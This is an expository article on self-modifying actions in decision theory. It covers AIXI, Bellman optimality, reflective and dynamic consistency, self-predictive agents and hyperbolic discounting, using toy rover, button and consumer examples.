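# Self-modifying actions in decision theory and whether an agent's policy stays optimal

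## Actions that change how an agent will decide later

A self-modifying action changes what an agent will do in other situations by altering the agent itself, not by giving it new information. Examples include a program rewriting its own code and a person taking a drug that will cloud their judgement for the evening. The standard models mostly leave these actions out. They assume that an agent's actions cannot change its rule for choosing, and the usual proofs that an optimal rule stays optimal depend on this assumption. If the agent can change its rule, showing that it will keep the rule, or at least not make it worse, requires a separate argument.

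### A rover and its policy

This section uses a small example to introduce its terms. A rover on Mars wakes each morning to a clear or dusty sky, with equal probability, and can either drive or wait. If it drives under a clear sky, it collects 10 rock samples. If it drives in dust, it has a 0.3 probability of collecting 10 samples and a 0.7 probability of losing 10 it already had. If it waits, it collects nothing.

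The rover is the *agent*, and what its camera shows is its *observation* (many papers write "percept"). The number of samples serves as *utility*, a measure of how good an outcome is for the agent. The *expected utility* of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that the agent gives it:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

where a is the action, o runs over the outcomes and u(o) is the utility of each. Driving in dust comes to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4, so waiting, at 0, is better.

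A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent could face. Two observations and two actions allow four of them, and the names are only for convenience:

| Policy | Clear sky | Dusty sky | Expected samples per morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | drive | wait | 5 |
| Reckless | drive | drive | 3 |
| Idle | wait | wait | 0 |
| Perverse | wait | drive | −2 |

The Cautious policy is optimal. A *decision procedure*, unlike a policy, is the method by which the agent arrives at its actions. The rover could recalculate the expected utilities every morning, or it could read "clear: drive, dusty: wait" off a list that an engineer wrote years ago. Both procedures produce the same policy. When writers in this field say that an agent "prefers" something, they generally mean only that its procedure ranks that thing higher.

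Suppose the rover can either drive to the next ridge today or plug into a maintenance port and load a patch that makes it drive whatever the weather. Driving to the ridge changes its position, its battery charge and the sky it will see tomorrow. It may therefore act differently tomorrow, but it will still use the same rule to choose an action based on the sky. The patch changes the rule itself, replacing Cautious with Reckless, and from then on the rover averages 2 fewer samples a morning. A rover that includes this effect in its calculation will not load the patch.

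### What counts as self-modification

Learning usually does not count as self-modification. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, define a policy as a function from the agent's whole history of actions and observations to its next action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps running estimates of what each action is worth in each state and revises them as rewards come in. Everitt and colleagues say that a Q-learning agent does not rewrite its policy, even though its response to a given state changes over time, because the same rule maps history to action throughout. If a rover gets stuck in dust twice and never drives in dust again, then "stop driving in dust after getting stuck twice" was part of its policy from the start.

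In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as an idealised learning agent that adapts its actions to what it observes, but whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think the game could directly alter their brain.

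Storing a memory also changes the agent's observation rather than its policy. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats any internal state that persists, including memory, as part of the observation. An earlier post by the computer scientist Wei Dai, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), makes the same division, separating the agent's source code, S, from a string of bits, X, that holds all its memories and sensory data. A rover that writes "ridge road blocked" in its log will take another road tomorrow because X has changed, even though S is the same.

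Editing S is the obvious case of self-modification, but damage also counts. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer. An action is self-modifying if it causes a different rule to choose the agent's later actions, whether or not the agent intended the change.

Demski and colleagues use the case of a robot that alters its own circuitry with a soldering iron, and they pair it with a harmless look-alike in which the robot only pretends to, so well that no outside observer could tell. The pairing is useful because it strips away everything else about the act. The time spent and the spectacle are the same in both cases, and what remains is the change to later choices. (The same pairing lets them define an *effective policy*, which produces the outward behaviour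 of a self-modifying policy without any self-modification.)

An agent can also shape later decisions by building another agent and handing the work over to it. Much of the literature treats this as the same problem as self-modification. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the environment she acts on. Alexei can regard himself as an unchanging atom; he may choose actions to learn which game he is in, but never to change how he thinks. Emmy's future self is part of her environment, and Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares her goals and keeping her own goals as they are. In practice, though, they allow that someone building a separate agent more directly faces the problem of giving it the right goals.

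Demski and colleagues define the common element precisely in terms of trust. An agent at one moment trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the opportunity. The two may be the same agent at different times, or an AI system and its maker, and trust is always defined relative to a stated set of possible modifications. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, much as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor.

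### Whether there is a line at all

Definitions of self-modification differ. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines it as an agent's ability to alter the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) classifies some present-day machine learning as partial self-modification, because it changes parts such as a model's architecture or learning algorithm within a fixed framework. By the standard of Everitt and colleagues, that fixed framework is a fixed policy, so the same system does not modify itself at all.

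Whether to track a system's components or only its map from history to action depends mostly on the purpose. Checking whether the system can still learn from its data requires tracking the components, because the relevant learning guarantees hold only if the range of models it could turn itself into stays limited. The map is enough to judge whether its choices stay optimal.

A more radical objection is that the physical world has no sharp line between self-modification and other actions. Emmy is made of the same material as her surroundings, so every action she takes also rearranges part of her. An ordinary computer keeps code and data in one memory, so the division into S and X is an engineer's convention. Suppose the rover writes the false note "dust is harmless" in its log, and another rover edits the line of its code that handles dust. Both might flip a similar number of bits and drive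 in dust from then on, yet only the edit counts as self-modification.

Building a successor raises the same problem. If the rover builds a second rover and can predict everything it will do, the second rover's behaviour is a consequence of an ordinary action, like the path of a stone pushed downhill. But if the second rover is an agent in its own right, building it changed who decides. The second rover's physical makeup does not determine which description is correct.

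The usual reply is that a model can separate self-modifying actions from other actions even though nature does not, just as geometry uses straight lines that nobody has ever found. Demski and colleagues list the available actions, mark some as self-modifying, and specify which entries of the policy each of these overwrites. Another approach, which doesn't depend on physical details, is to ask before the agent faces a problem whether it would prefer that some other agent face it instead. If it would prefer at least one other agent, it self-modifies on that problem.

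The reply preserves the theorems, but it does not show whether a particular machine fits the model, and a proof about the listed actions does not cover an action that the modeller failed to mark. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows the self-modifying consequences of its actions, and they call relaxing that assumption an important next step.

### Dynamic and reflective consistency

An agent is *dynamically consistent* if a plan it judges best now will still seem best to it when the time comes to carry it out. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a more exact version for short sequences of choices in which the agent learns nothing relevant along the way. A plan specifies an act for each point of choice. It is *choosable* if picking it would be rational for an agent who could select a whole plan at once, and *implementable* if following it would be rational at every point of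 choice. Schwarz's principle requires every choosable plan to be implementable.

Some writers use the term more loosely, for any agent that never breaks a plan. An agent can meet this looser standard by predicting its own lapses and adopting only plans it will keep. It still does not satisfy Schwarz's principle if it would later abandon the plan it would most like to choose.

Odysseus's preferences are dynamically inconsistent. Far from the Sirens, he would choose to hear the song and sail on, but within earshot he will want to steer for the rocks. So he has his crew tie him to the mast. This takes away options but leaves his judgement just as bad, so it is not a self-modifying action. Taking a drug that made him indifferent to the song would have been one, and would have worked as well. The LessWrong encyclopedia entry *updateless decision theory* notes that dynamically inconsistent AI systems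 have an incentive to modify themselves and that doing so is inherently risky.

An agent has *reflective consistency* if it does not prefer to change its decision procedure when given the chance. An agent that expects to abandon its best plan normally lacks this property, since it would like its later self to decide differently. But an agent can also lack it without expecting to abandon its best plan, as the following dilemma shows.

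At noon, a rover must visit either Argo, a depot with 5 samples, or Borealis, a depot with 8. An inspector who can read the rover's computations will destroy 100 samples from its store unless it picks the depot that comes first in the alphabet without estimating what either is worth. If the rover calculates, it loses the 100 wherever it goes, so it prefers Borealis (−92) to Argo (−95). The rover is dynamically consistent because it has this preference at both dawn and noon. But if it could replace its decision procedure at dawn with an alphabetical rule, it would gain 5 samples instead of losing 92. It is reflectively inconsistent in this dilemma because it would prefer to use a different procedure.

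Decision theorists add a *fairness assumption*, which says that the environment's rewards depend on what an agent does or would do, not on how it computes its choice. Demski and colleagues give the example that punishing an agent for walking east is fair, since it could walk elsewhere, but punishing it for being written in C++ rather than Python is unfair. They think every theorem about tiling needs an assumption like this, because an environment could otherwise punish tiling itself.

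Reflective consistency also doesn't guarantee that an agent's successors will think as it does. In *Reflective stability*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers a satisficer, an agent content with any option whose expected utility clears some threshold. It will approve of building another satisficer, so it is reflectively consistent. But it may also approve of building a maximiser, since that option clears the threshold too. An agent is reflectively *stable* in some respect only if every successor it would build thinks as it does in that respect.

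### How strong a guarantee

The theorems in this field differ in a similar way, so papers that all seem to prove that an agent "won't modify itself" may prove quite different things.

The weakest result is that *some optimal policy never self-modifies*. Hibbard proved a result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for policies that output both an action and the policy to use next. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate and that the environment cannot read or write the agent's program. It also adopts the convention that the agent switches policy only for a strict improvement, since switching otherwise seems pointless. Under those conditions the optimal policy always selects itself, though other policies that the agent rates as equally good might not.

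A stronger result is that *no self-modifying action is strictly preferred*. Demski and colleagues prove theorems of this form, in which some action that leaves the policy alone always does at least as well as any that changes it. This is stronger because it concerns the actual agent rather than an ideal policy. A rover running Reckless is a counterexample to the stronger statement only. Cautious is still an optimal policy that never uses the port, but this rover would gain 2 samples a morning by loading a Cautious patch, and it will prefer to do so if it can work that out. The two results nearly coincide for an agent that already chooses optimally after every possible history.

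The strongest result is that every policy an optimal agent adopts remains optimal. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that foresees the effects of its self-modifications and judges the future by its present utility function. Such an agent may modify itself, but any later policy will pick actions worth exactly as much, by the original utility function, as those the original policy would have picked. They argue that this is the guarantee that matters for safety, because one wants to know that "things cannot go wrong rather than things can go right".

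Ties between actions explain the difference, though many ties are harmless. If there were also hazy mornings on which driving and waiting were both worth 0, an optimal rover might load a patch that changed only its behaviour in haze, without losing any value. It might also accept a patch that made it behave foolishly at the bottom of a crater it will never enter. This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, which holds only *on-policy*, meaning for histories that the agent's own choices can lead to.

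Other ties exist only because the agent has made a mistake. Suppose the engineers built the rover to forecast its future by assuming that it will always follow its present policy. It predicts 5 samples a morning whether or not it loads Perverse. It therefore has no strict preference for the patch, and by its own forecast some optimal policy never loads it, so both of the weaker guarantees hold. But the rover could still load the patch, after which it would lose 2 samples a morning.

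Everitt and colleagues call such agents ignorant and point out that Hibbard's result also holds for them. If this rover broke ties in favour of staying the same, it would be safe, but only until the port also supplied a little battery charge.

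## AIXI and other models with a policy that nothing can overwrite

The standard models of sequential choice forecast an agent's future by assuming it will always follow its present policy. This assumption is correct within those models because nothing in them can change the policy, though it would seem like a design flaw in a machine such as a rover.

### The loop of action and percept

The textbook model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. At each step the world is in a state s. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

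AIXI is an ideal reinforcement learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It uses the same loop without the Markov assumption. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a percept (an observation and a reward), and the history h is everything exchanged so far. An environment ν is any rule that gives the probability of the next percept e from the history and the latest action.

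AIXI does not know which environment it is in, so it averages over a vast class of them, roughly all those that a computer program could simulate:

ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

Each environment ν starts with weight 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. After each percept, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments in which that percept was likely.

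Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define AIXI as the agent that acts optimally with respect to this mixture. If it plans as far as step m, it chooses

a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m) · (r_t + … + r_m)

where each "max" ranges over one of the agent's own moves and each sum over the percepts that might follow it. No computer could carry out this calculation, and AIXI serves as a standard against which to compare agents that people can build.

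Actions appear in ξ only as inputs, so AIXI has beliefs about which percepts will follow an action but not about which actions it will take. It computes its actions by planning.

### Why an optimal policy stays optimal

In a simple example, an agent makes two moves on a machine. It first presses either button A, for a reward of 0, or button B, for a reward of 1. It then either pulls a lever, for a reward of 10, or leaves it alone, for a reward of 0.

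*Backward induction* solves the problem starting from the last move. Whichever button the agent has pressed, its best second move is to pull the lever, so reaching the second move is worth 10. That makes A worth 0 + 10 = 10 and B worth 1 + 10 = 11. The optimal policy is to press B and then pull the lever, and pulling the lever is still optimal once the agent has pressed B.

The general version uses a pair of equations known as the Bellman equations, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

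V^π(h) = Q^π(h, π(h))

Q^π(h, a) = E[ r + γ · V^π(hae) ]

V^π(h) is the value of following policy π from history h onwards. Q^π(h, a) is the value of taking action a now and following π afterwards, and hae is the history after action a and percept e. The discount factor γ makes each reward count for less, by a constant proportion, the later it arrives. (Some other ways of discounting break the argument below even if nothing touches the policy.)

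Suppose that π is optimal at the start, but that after some history h′, k steps in, another policy would do better by Δ. Let p be the probability that an agent following π reaches h′, and let π′ be the policy that follows the better policy from h′ onwards and π everywhere else. At the start, π′ is worth γ^k · p · Δ more than π, so if p is above zero, π was not optimal. An optimal policy therefore stays optimal at every history it has some chance of reaching. A policy found by backward induction is also optimal at the histories it has no chance of reaching, because backward induction picks a best action after every history.

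The proof needs the agent to use the patched policy when it arrives at h′. Only then can the proof count the gain Δ. In the equations, this assumption is the small π on the right-hand side of the second line: after taking a and seeing e, the agent goes on following π, whatever a was. The MDP version hides it a little better:

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ]

Here V*(s′) is the value of the next state to an agent that will choose the best action there. For an agent that foresees its own modifications, Everitt and colleagues replace the second π with the policy the action installs.

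### What the model misses about button B

Now suppose button B also rewires the agent so that it leaves the lever alone on the second move. The fixed-policy model cannot represent this rewiring, so its forecast does not change.

| First move | Forecast by the model | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 + 10 = 11 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

The agent presses B and gets 1. The theorem is still true, and "press B, then pull the lever" is still the optimal policy in the model, but the agent no longer has that policy.

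If B pays any bonus b above zero and the lever pays L, the model favours B, and the agent ends up with b instead of L, however large L is. This is again the ignorant agent that Everitt and colleagues describe.

An agent that assumes nothing can overwrite its policy will not necessarily learn otherwise from experience. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer and make it misbehave. If AIXI ran the robot, it would keep going back into those rooms, planning each time to behave properly.

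The same could happen with the buttons. Suppose a technician restores the agent's wiring after every round, and the agent's log shows that it pressed B, did not pull the lever and got 1. Nothing in the log contradicts the belief that pulling the lever after B pays 10, so the forecast stays at 11.

Much depends on what the log records. Wyeth and Hutter devised a "hardened" AIXI that recalculates its true action history at every step, so that it can treat a corrupted action as something the environment did. This agent would find that it had chosen to pull the lever after pressing B and had received nothing, and it could learn this as an ordinary fact about the machine and press A next time. But the remedy works only for temporary faults, because after a permanent rewiring there is no AIXI left to do the recalculating.

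### Reasons for leaving these actions out

Leaving self-modification out keeps the model simple. A policy is one function and an environment is another, and together they determine the probability of every history. If actions could also change the policy, the model would have to track which policy was in force at each step, and the value of one policy would depend on the values of all those it might install. Excluding self-modification also allows the short proof above, which doesn't depend on how the agent was built. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) want to replace the separation of agent and environment, but even they call it "quite successful as a working hypothesis". The separation is nearly accurate for an ordinary chess program, which has no move that edits its own code.

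Letting an agent switch to any policy at all also runs into a mathematical obstacle. The Mars rover has two actions and can see two skies, so it has four possible policies. Adding four patches, one to install each policy, gives it six actions. Six actions under two skies allow 6² = 36 policies, most of which have no patch. Adding a patch for each of those gives the rover 38 actions and 1,444 policies. Demski and colleagues call this a "recursive explosion".

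Infinitely many actions would not help, as a version of Cantor's diagonal argument shows. Suppose that every policy has a name, and that the agent can install any policy by choosing its name. Let D be a policy that, after any history in which the agent has just chosen a name p, takes a different action from the one the policy named p would take. D differs from every named policy in at least one situation, so it has no name, which contradicts the assumption. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion by comparing sizes. If every policy could be part of an action, the set of policies would be larger than itself, which is impossible.

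This reason for excluding self-modification is weaker than it looks, because it shows that some policies must lack names, not that actions cannot change policies. Everitt and colleagues suggest using computer programs as the names, and they prove that one can assume an optimal policy has a name. Demski and colleagues also avoid the explosion by using a fixed list of marked actions. So a modeller who leaves out self-modification altogether does it for convenience.

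### Putting the agent's wiring into the environment

An obvious repair is to keep the MDP and add the agent's wiring to its state, which is possible because the wiring is physical. Button B now leads to the state "second move, rewired", in which the best available payoff is 0. B is therefore worth 1 + 0 = 1 and A is worth 10, so backward induction picks A, and the proof applies unchanged.

However, the modeller had to decide which actions are available in the rewired state. If pulling the lever is one of them, the optimal policy is to pull it, and the value of B goes back up to 11. To get the right answer, the modeller must specify that a rewired agent can only leave the lever alone. The "policy" in the proof then belongs to a separate chooser, who acts through the wiring and can choose only where the wiring allows it, so it is no longer the policy that the wiring embodies. The more of the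 agent the modeller moves into the state, the less this chooser can decide. If the state includes the circuits that do the calculating, physics determines every move after the first instant.

The proof then holds for whoever picks the agent's first program. Orseau and Ring follow this idea to its end in three stages. They begin with a self-modifying agent that has limited time and memory and outputs both an action and the policy it will use next. They then let the environment intervene: the agent proposes its next policy, but the environment determines which policy it actually gets. In the last stage, the *space-time-embedded* agent, the environment also does the agent's computing. The value of such an agent is

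V(π_1 … π_{t−1}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_1 … π_{t−1}) · [ γ_t · u(π_1 … π_t) + V(π_1 … π_t) ]

where π_t is the content of the agent's part of the world at time t, ρ is a model of how the world develops, u is utility and γ_t is the weight on step t. The optimal agent is the initial program π_1 with the highest value, out of all those no longer than a given number of bits.

AIXI's formula has a "max" at every move. This one has a single maximisation, over π_1, and it takes place before anything happens. Orseau and Ring draw the conclusion themselves: only the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. (They add that the programmers are part of the environment too.)

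The winning program need not calculate expected utility or represent u at all. For the two buttons, the list "press A, pull the lever" does as well as the most sophisticated reasoner. Orseau and Ring give the example of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed local rules, in which the agent starts as a small patch of cells. Utility is 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, and moving patterns from outside may destroy it. The optimal agent is the starting patch whose heart lasts longest on average. It may have to learn about its surroundings and respond cleverly, but only because doing so helps the heart survive. As the automaton runs, the boundary between the patch and its surroundings may blur or vanish.

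This framework is so general that it guarantees little. Orseau and Ring point out that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner can do as well in the long run as every other learner in every environment. For any given agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. A fairness assumption would rule out such an environment, but their framework does not include one. Wyeth and Hutter think the most extreme version of the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

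### Agents that predict their own actions

A less drastic change is to have the agent maximise only over its present action and predict its later ones, whereas AIXI maximises over all of them. Catt and colleagues' agent, Self-AIXI, has AIXI's mixture over environments, ξ, and a second mixture, ζ, over the policies it might be running. It updates ζ on its own past actions, just as it updates ξ on its percepts. It then picks the action with the highest value, assuming that its later actions will follow ζ.

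This lets Self-AIXI represent the rewiring, because "After pressing B, I leave the lever alone" is a valid hypothesis about a policy. Suppose Self-AIXI is sure it will pull the lever after A, and gives probability q to pulling it after B. Then A is worth 10 and B is worth 1 + 10q, so it presses A if q is below 0.9. If the technician restores its wiring between rounds, a few rounds of pressing B should bring q below 0.9.

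Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance nevertheless converges to AIXI's. As ζ gets better at predicting the agent's behaviour, choosing the best next action given ζ comes close to choosing the best one given what the agent will actually do later. A policy that can barely be improved at any single step is then close to optimal overall. They also compared computable approximations of the two agents in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

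The proof assumes that the agent's actual policy is among those in ζ. It also needs a condition that Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", which limits how far the agent can fall short of optimal after actions it would not normally take. On average, its shortfall after the worst possible next action must be at most 1 + α times its shortfall after the action it does take, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic cases.

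Wyeth objects that the off-policy assumption more or less presupposes the conclusion, and gives a simple case in which such an assumption can fail. An agent on an island values reaching another island at 10, staying at 5 and drowning at 0. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it thinks there is only a 0.4 chance that it will choose to swim, it values jumping in at 4, so it stays. It therefore never sees itself swim, and its estimate never improves. AIXI, if it knew the same facts about the water, would jump in because it assumes that it will make the best choice later.

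An agent that assumes its policy is fixed ignores the possibility of rewiring and trusts its later self completely. That trust is disastrous in the buttons example, but the swimmer needs it. An agent that doesn't make the assumption needs another reason to trust its later self.

### Fitting the agent into its own hypotheses

An agent can learn to trust itself only if its own behaviour is among the possibilities it considers. AIXI does not meet this condition, because every environment it considers is easier to compute than AIXI itself. This excludes any world that contains an AIXI agent.

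*Reflective oracles* avoid this problem. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes them as devices that report whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with probability above a given threshold. The program may itself query the oracle, which raises a version of the liar paradox, because a program could check whether it is more likely than not to output 1 and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when the true probability equals the threshold. The contrary program then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

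With such an oracle, an agent as powerful as AIXI can be part of the worlds it considers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) shows that when several such agents interact, the world each one believes it faces has an optimal strategy within the same class of strategies. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach, partly because an ordinary program can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. They say the main limitation of reflective AIXI is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself.

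Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, still count this kind of agent as "decoupled", because it does not model its own policy as part of the world. It can imagine a world that contains an agent just like itself, but like AIXI, it plans by assuming that its own later moves will be the best ones. Faced with the two buttons, it forecasts 11 for B.

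Wyeth and Hutter's *Joint AIXI* does not use an oracle. It treats the entire history, including its own actions, as a single sequence and predicts it with a universal mixture over sequences. Each action shifts the weights on the hypotheses, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world, as *evidential decision theory* recommends. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, found two natural ways to extend evidential decision theory to a series of choices, but only one way to extend causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes.

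Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very easy environment, in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some infinite sequences of actions, the probability the agent gives to the correct string of rewards falls towards zero. This cannot happen with AIXI's own mixture, because one of its hypotheses is the copying environment, which predicts every reward with certainty. The probability of the correct string therefore never drops below roughly that hypothesis's starting weight. In the joint mixture, a hypothesis must also predict the actions, so if they follow no computable pattern, it can predict every reward correctly and still lose weight.

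*Normalisation* restores part of the result. Some programs in the mixture may stop producing output, so the probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalising divides each probability by the total. If the agent gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.01 to the wrong one, this raises the 0.6 to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic environment of the class, whatever the actions. In the copying environment, therefore, the missing probability was unassigned rather than assigned to the wrong reward. Whether anything similar holds for environments that involve chance is an open problem, and they think it unlikely.

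The failure is also a worst-case result. Joint AIXI's actions lie outside its own hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions. They do not know whether the agent would ever produce such a sequence of actions on its own.

Meulemans and colleagues combine the joint approach with hypotheses rich enough to include the agent. They define a "universe" as a single distribution that generates both actions and percepts. Their agent holds a mixture, ρ, over universes and derives models of both its environment and itself from ρ. They use either reflective oracles or a new construction, the *reflective universal inductor*, to ensure that the true universe is among the candidates. They focus mainly on how agents interact. Two copies of such an agent can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do.

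When this agent plans, however, much of its self-knowledge drops out. To find what Meulemans and colleagues call the *embedded best response*, it removes the self-model from ρ, puts a candidate policy π in its place, and looks for the best π:

ρ^π(history) = Π π(a_t | h) · ρ(e_t | h, a_t)

Suppose the agent has learned that it leaves the lever alone 99% of the time after pressing B. This calculation replaces that prediction with "pull the lever", so B is worth 11 again. Joint AIXI has the same problem because it also maximises at every later move. Both agents learn from their own past actions, but they plan as though nothing could overwrite their policy.

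Wyeth's *self-reflective AIXI* uses a joint mixture with a reflective oracle, but it plans only one step ahead and predicts its later actions. It can therefore learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, or after pressing B. Wyeth proposed a self-trust condition to recover something like the Bellman result. If the world is deterministic and the agent is confident enough in the true environment combined with its own policy, then its policy should be close to optimal. An agent that makes the best choice at each step and expects to keep doing so would then not need a guarantee that its policy is fixed.

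Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent may underestimate actions that it never takes. In the island example, an agent that stays put can be correctly 99% sure of its own policy. But it assigns that 99% to a hypothesis in which it does not jump, so its estimate of what would happen if it jumped depends only on the other 1%, under which it may expect to sink. Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks that a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

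## A planner whose discounting makes it disagree with its later self

The Bellman argument in the previous section used a constant discount factor, under which the agent's preference between two future rewards doesn't change as they get closer. Under many other ways of discounting, that preference can change, so a policy that the agent considers optimal now may seem wrong to it later, even if nothing has overwritten the policy. Such an agent may predict its later choices perfectly and still have a reason to interfere with them.

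### Strotz's consumer

The classic case comes from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock of goods to use up over a fixed period and faces no uncertainty. The consumer chooses the plan with the highest total utility, giving less weight to utility further in the future. Strotz asked whether the consumer would keep to the plan if free to reconsider it later.

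Suppose a consumer has 330 units to use over three days and weights each day's utility by 1/(1 + delay), with the delay in days. Economists call this *hyperbolic* discounting. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights, which are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. That gives 180 units today, 90 tomorrow and 60 the day after. The next morning 150 units remain, as planned. But the two remaining days now have weights of 1 and 1/2, so the best division is 100 and 50, and the consumer uses 10 more units that day than planned.

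A consumer who keeps reconsidering follows only the beginning of each plan before switching to another. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift. The consumer always follows the same policy of dividing whatever is left according to today's weights, but ranks that policy differently against others over time.

The disagreement arises because the weights depend on delay rather than calendar date. Strotz's example is a glass of champagne next September 26. Its weight stays the same as the date approaches if he values it because that day is his birthday, but rises if he discounts it because it is far away.

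### Ten units on day 10 or fifteen on day 11

The effect is clearer in a single choice. On day 10, a planner can take 10 units or wait and receive 15 on day 11. The table compares the two options under hyperbolic weights and under geometric weights, which shrink by a constant factor each day, here 0.9.

| Discounting | Day of judgement | 10 units on day 10 | 15 units on day 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
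| Hyperbolic | Day 0 | 10/11 ≈ 0.91 | 15/12 = 1.25 |
| Hyperbolic | Day 10 | 10 | 15/2 = 7.5 |
| Geometric | Day 0 | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Geometric | Day 10 | 10 | 13.5 |

A planner with hyperbolic weights prefers waiting on day 0 but not on day 10, a change called a *preference reversal*. It values the two options equally on day 9, so if it wants to force itself to wait, it must do so before then.

On day 0, the planner values binding itself to wait at 1.25 − 0.91 = 0.34. A unit received on day 0 has a weight of 1, so the planner would give up as much as 0.34 units that day to reliably prevent its later self from taking the 10 units. It would also accept a binding contract that gave it only 11 units on day 11 instead of 15.

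With geometric weights, the 15 is worth 1.35 times as much as the 10 on every day up to day 10, so the planner will wait without a lock and gains nothing from one. An impatient planner has no use for a lock either. At a factor of 0.6 a day, it prefers the 10 on day 0 and still prefers it on day 10, by 10 to 9.

Human choices often look more like the hyperbolic rows. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives an example: many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Strotz chose to receive his nine-month salary in twelve monthly payments, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner.

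### Naive, sophisticated and committed planners

A hyperbolic planner's response to the reversal depends on whether it predicts the reversal. A *naive* planner expects to carry out its present plan. It forecasts 1.25 with or without the lock, so it won't give up anything to get the lock, and on day 10 it takes the 10. Everitt and colleagues are describing this kind of planner when they call time inconsistency "an artifact of bad planning", since the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions.

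A planner that disagrees with its later self can end up with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can stop at the first step for a reward of 1/2, at the second for 2/3, at the third for 3/4, and so on. The agent counts only rewards from the current step and the next. At every step, stopping at the next step looks better than stopping now, so the agent never stops and receives nothing.

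A *sophisticated* planner foresees that it will take the 10, so it values the choice at 0.91 and would pay for the lock. If no lock is available, it chooses the best plan among those it will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. If it is offered 1 unit on day 0 to give up the later choice, it accepts, because 1 is more than 0.91. The naive planner refuses the same offer because it expects 1.25, and then ends up taking the 10.

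Lattimore and Hutter model consistent planning as a game with one player for each time step, in which each player wants to maximise reward by its own weights. They prove that such a game has an equilibrium under mild conditions on the rewards, but it may have several. In the stopping problem, the agent could plan to stop at any odd time step or at any even one. Neither plan gives a later player a reason to deviate, but one yields 1/2 and the other 2/3. The first player would pick the better plan, but Lattimore and Hutter find it odd that the general question of how the players settle on an equilibrium has been neglected.

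Foresight can even make the outcome worse. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) found that sophisticated people put off unpleasant tasks less than naive people do, but are more prone to take rewards too early. Suppose the planner can take 8 units on day 10, 15 on day 11 or 27 on day 12. On day 10 it values these at 8, 7.5 and 9. The naive planner waits for the 27, but changes its mind on day 11 and takes the 15. The sophisticated planner knows on day 10 that it would take the 15 on day 11, so it compares 8 with 7.5 and takes the 8, the option it valued least on day 0.

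A *committed* planner has already bound itself with a lock or a contract, so it carries out the day-0 plan without modifying itself. The sophisticated planner needs to modify itself only if nothing external can bind it. The naive planner also needs a lock or a change to itself to follow the plan, but it sees no reason to seek either.

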